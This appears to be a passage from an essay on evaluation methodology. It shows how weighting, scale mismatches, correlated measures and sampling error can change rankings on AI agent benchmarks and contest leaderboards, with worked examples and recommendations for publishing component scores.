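Combining measures on different scales can also leave one of them with almost no effect on the total score. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from outside deep research, a contest in which teams improved AI agents that plan and carry out industrial maintenance tasks. Each team received a planning score and an execution score, both of which combined results on public tasks (60 percent), results on hidden tasks (30 percent) and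 a measure of semantic match (10 percent). The task results ran from 0 to 100 but the match measure ran only from 0 to 1, so despite its nominal 10 percent weight it added at most 0.05 points to either score.

Multiplying the match measure by 100, to put it on the same scale as the others, would have changed the winner. Smart Maintenance Crew officially beat WaterLevel by 0.227 points. With the rescaled measure, WaterLevel would have won by 0.126 points, and the third and fourth teams would have swapped places.

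The mix of tasks also acts as a set of weights, even when every task counts equally. Of the 70 tasks in the consulting benchmark by Asthana and colleagues, 13 require the agent to work out quantities the client has not listed, and 18 require it to follow a complicated output format. On the tasks with unlisted quantities, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.0, o3 46.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 19.5. On those with complicated formats, Gemini scored 68.0, o3 59.1 and Claude 12.8. o3 came first overall without leading on either type, and a different mix of tasks could have produced a different winner.

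### Rankings that survive reweighting

Asthana and colleagues tested how their score depends on the balance between yes-or-no checks and expert ratings, which count equally in the official version. They tried three versions that gave the ratings 60, 65 or 75 percent of the weight, and a fourth that weighted the checks and each rating by how well they predicted whether a response was acceptable. In the table's numbers, o3 ranks first, Gemini second and Claude third in every version, although the caption again gives the opposite order.

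The table's baseline row is also misleading because it omits the zero rule, which is used in the other rows. Claude therefore appears to lose about 11 points just from changing the weights. With the rule applied in every row, no agent's score moves by more than about 1.3 points.

None of the three simple reweightings gave the checks more than half of the score, but the published figures are enough to calculate scores for higher weights. With all the weight on the checks, o3 would score about 60, Gemini 54 and Claude 37. With all of it on the ratings, they would score about 63, 51 and 40. Each agent's score changes linearly between these extremes, and the order is the same at both, so no balance between checks and ratings changes it.

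Dominance also explains the result of the most thorough of these tests. In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) built an agent that searches scientific papers for a material's magnetic order, the pattern in which its atoms' magnetic moments point. They compared the full agent with the same model, Claude Sonnet 5, working from the abstracts of a single search and answering from memory. The total score weights correctness at 45 percent, detail at 25 percent, whether the most confident answer is current at 15 percent, and citation integrity at 15 percent. Sun and Peng recalculated the score for all 1,771 combinations of weights in steps of 5 percent.

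| | From memory | Single search | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.536 | 0.743 | 0.874 |
| Detail | 0.721 | 0.411 | 0.730 |
| Most confident answer is current | 0.417 | 0.778 | 0.889 |
| Citation integrity | 0.425 | 0.812 | 0.867 |
| Total | 0.548 | 0.676 | 0.839 |

The full agent came first every time. It leads on all four measures, so the result was certain before anyone tried the first combination.

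Second place depends more on the weights, because the single search beats answering from memory on three measures but loses on detail by 0.31. If the weight on detail rose above about 47 percent, with the other three weights keeping their proportions, answering from memory would come second. Its detail score makes it look better than it is, as Qwen3-32B's deference rate does for that model, because detail counts only where an answer matched the key. From memory, the model matched the key on 15 of the 18 materials, probably the ones it knew best.

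Sun and Peng had good reason to check whether the choice of weights changed the rankings. Early in the project, with results for only a few materials, the full agent and answering from memory each came first under about 45 percent of weightings. They then fixed the weights before running the remaining materials, and committed to never reporting the total without its four parts.

A ranking can pass a sensitivity test that doesn't vary the most important weight. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a hidden tree of Wikipedia facts a research report covers. Breadth measures coverage of the main branches, depth measures how far the report follows chains of related facts, and the overall score is their geometric mean. The researchers ranked 16 agents on 144 tasks, then raised and lowered each of four parameters in the breadth and depth formulas.

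The rankings hardly changed. The lowest rank correlation with the original was 0.976, where 1 means an identical order. Of the 120 pairs of agents, at most six swapped places in any one test, and at most two of those pairs were more than half a point apart both before and after the swap. The sensitive parameter was the one that sets how much a fact counts compared with the facts below it in the tree.

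These tests did not vary the balance between breadth and depth. In 26 of the 120 pairs of agents, one agent has the higher published average for breadth and the other for depth, so a different balance could reverse their order. For example, Qwen3.8 Max, running in the researchers' own search framework, scored 46.6 on breadth and 50.4 on depth, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.1 and 54.0. Qwen is ahead on the geometric mean, 47.94 to 47.80, but GPT-5.6 Sol would be ahead by 0.05 points on a plain average of breadth and depth. Claude Opus 5 leads on both and would stay first under any weights.

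### Close contests and correlated measures

Smart Maintenance Crew won the industrial maintenance contest with 56.5 on planning and 57.3 on execution, while the runner-up, WaterLevel, scored 60.0 and 54.6. The two teams would tie if execution got about 56 percent of the weight, and WaterLevel would have won with any lower weight. The organizers chose 60 percent because they considered execution harder and more relevant to real use. That is a sensible reason to favour execution, but it doesn't justify choosing 60 percent over 55. Third and fourth place were even closer, at 51.864 and 51.863, and would tie at almost exactly the official 60 percent.

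Patel and colleagues varied the execution weight and the scale of the match measure together. The official winner stayed first in 44 percent of the 80 combinations. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, averaged 0.61 between the official ranking and the alternatives. On average, about one pair of teams in five therefore changed order.

The top scores tend to be closer together on larger leaderboards. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ranks 4,576 language models by their average on six tests. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The top model changed in 38 percent of them, and 23 different models reached first place. The official leader ranked only 441st on the mathematics test.

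The 38 percent figure depends on how the weights are drawn, so it is not the probability that the official ranking is wrong. The top model changed in 12 percent of trials when Sha and Zhao kept the random weights close to equal, and in 63 percent when they allowed extreme weights. With only two measures, the crossing weight, at which two models tie, can be found without choosing how to draw the weights.

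The leaderboard's measures are also strongly correlated. When two tests rank models almost identically, moving weight between them changes little, but giving each an equal share counts their common ability twice. Two of the six tests, BBH (reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (mostly knowledge), have a rank correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro left the overall order much the same, with a Kendall's tau of 0.946, but moved the leader to fourth place.

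To estimate how many different things a set of tests measures, Sha and Zhao use its effective dimensionality. They split the variation in the scores into independent components, and if component $i$ accounts for a share $\lambda_i$ of the variation, then

$$\text{ED}=\frac{1}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The measure would be 6 for six unrelated tests with equal variation and 1 for six copies of one test. The leaderboard's value is 1.7, so weighting each test equally is far from weighting each ability equally.

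Negatively correlated measures cause the opposite problem, because a composite cannot follow both. If two standardized measures have a correlation $\rho$, an equally weighted composite has a correlation with each of them of

$$\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

Any other positive weights raise one of these correlations and lower the other. Among 188 well-known models, the mathematics test and MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, had a correlation of −0.64, so no weighting gives a composite a correlation above 0.42 with both. A user who cares about either ability would learn little from the combined rank.

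However, correlations can change with the set of models. Among all 4,576 models, the same two tests had a correlation of about +0.50. Across the five models in *DRNOISE*, clean accuracy and 100 minus conditional deference have a correlation of −0.66, but removing Qwen3-32B changes it to +0.49. Five models are too few to show whether capable agents are generally easier or harder to mislead.

### Sampling error

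An agent can rank first under every set of weights and still owe its lead to the chance selection of tasks. In the consulting benchmark, changing the weights moved scores by at most 1.3 points, while the 95 percent confidence interval for o3's score of 61.4 runs from 55.2 to 67.5, about six points either way. Asthana and colleagues found that o3's lead over Claude was too large to attribute to chance, but that its 8.8-point lead over Gemini was not. Ranking the agents by tasks won would have put Gemini ahead of o3, with 26.3 of the 70 tasks to o3's 24.8 when ties are shared.

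In the industrial maintenance contest, sampling error was a bigger problem than the weights. The hidden test had 11 tasks, too few to separate the top two teams under any choice of weights. Each task was worth about 9 points of the hidden score. Hidden results had a weight of 30 percent and execution a weight of 60 percent, so one more solved task would add 1.6 points to a team's final score, about seven times the winning margin. The 13 teams' public and hidden execution scores also showed no sign of agreement, with a rank correlation of −0.13.

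A crossing weight has sampling error too. Suppose that the robustness scores of agents A and B each come from 100 independent tasks, which gives the 0.25 gap between them a standard error of about 0.07. Suppose also that the 0.20 gap in faithfulness has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, A's lead at weight $w$ has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}(w)=\sqrt{w^2(0.03)^2+(1-w)^2(0.07)^2}.$$

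The lead is clear at the 95 percent level when it is more than 1.96 times this figure. B is clearly ahead when the weight on faithfulness is below about 0.36, and A is clearly ahead when it is above about 0.68. Between these values, which include equal weights, neither is clearly ahead. Reporting only the crossing weight of 0.56 would suggest much more precision than the test has.

The same applies to second place in *DRNOISE*. Based on the variation over three runs, the standard error is about 1.5 points for DeepSeek's lead in the clean condition and 1.7 points for GPT-5.4's lead in the noisy one. If one lead shrinks by one standard error and the other grows by one, the weight at which the two models swap places can fall between 0.61 and 0.75. These errors reflect only repeated runs on the same 100 tasks. A new set of tasks would add uncertainty and might remove DeepSeek's 7-point clean-condition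 lead, in which case GPT-5.4 would rank second at every weight.

In *MagTrace*, too, the full agent's dominance depends partly on a lead that may not be real. Its advantage in detail over answering from memory is 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.137 to 0.138. Sun and Peng calculated this interval from 10,000 random draws of 18 materials from the original 18, allowing repeats. They recalculated the scores of all three versions on each draw, so the effect of a hard material, which lowers all the scores together, cancels out in the differences.

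In a repeat of the experiment with three newer Claude models, the full agent had the highest average each time, but with two of the models its lead over answering from memory was within the uncertainty. With those same two models, answering from memory also beat the single search, reversing the original order of second and third place.

Resampling cannot detect an error that all the tasks share. If the verifier scored one agent's writing more harshly, or the model that wrote the tasks introduced a bias, every resample would contain the same error. Claude Opus 4.8 built the trees, questions and criteria for *DRBench Pro*, and Claude Opus 5 ranked first. When Huang, Yan and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 rebuild ten of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points. With only ten tasks, the change may be due to chance, but it is larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring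 agents on the full leaderboard.

### What a leaderboard should publish

A reader can't recover any of this from a single column of totals. A leaderboard that combines measures should publish each one separately, on its original scale, with its denominator and the number of cases behind it. It should also give the formula for any rescaling and the rule for missing values. The industrial maintenance contest published its aggregation formula, and checking each term's range before releasing the results would have shown that 10 percent of the weight was inactive.

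The organizers should choose the weights before seeing the results and give a reason for them. If a weight can represent something measurable, such as how often users encounter false documents, the organizers should state the value they assumed so that someone with a better estimate can replace it.

For each pair of neighbours in the ranking, the leaderboard can state whether one agent dominates the other and, if not, at what weight their order reverses. To account for sampling error, the organizers can resample the tasks as Sun and Peng did and record how often each agent comes first at each weight. Agents that the data can't separate should share a rank. For A and B, the entry might read: "B leads if faithfulness counts for less than 36 percent, A leads if it counts for more than 68 percent, and the order is uncertain in between."

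Publishing each agent's results on every task would let readers recalculate the rankings with their own weights and mix of tasks. A law firm, for instance, could count only the legal questions, though its confidence intervals would be wider because there would be fewer tasks.
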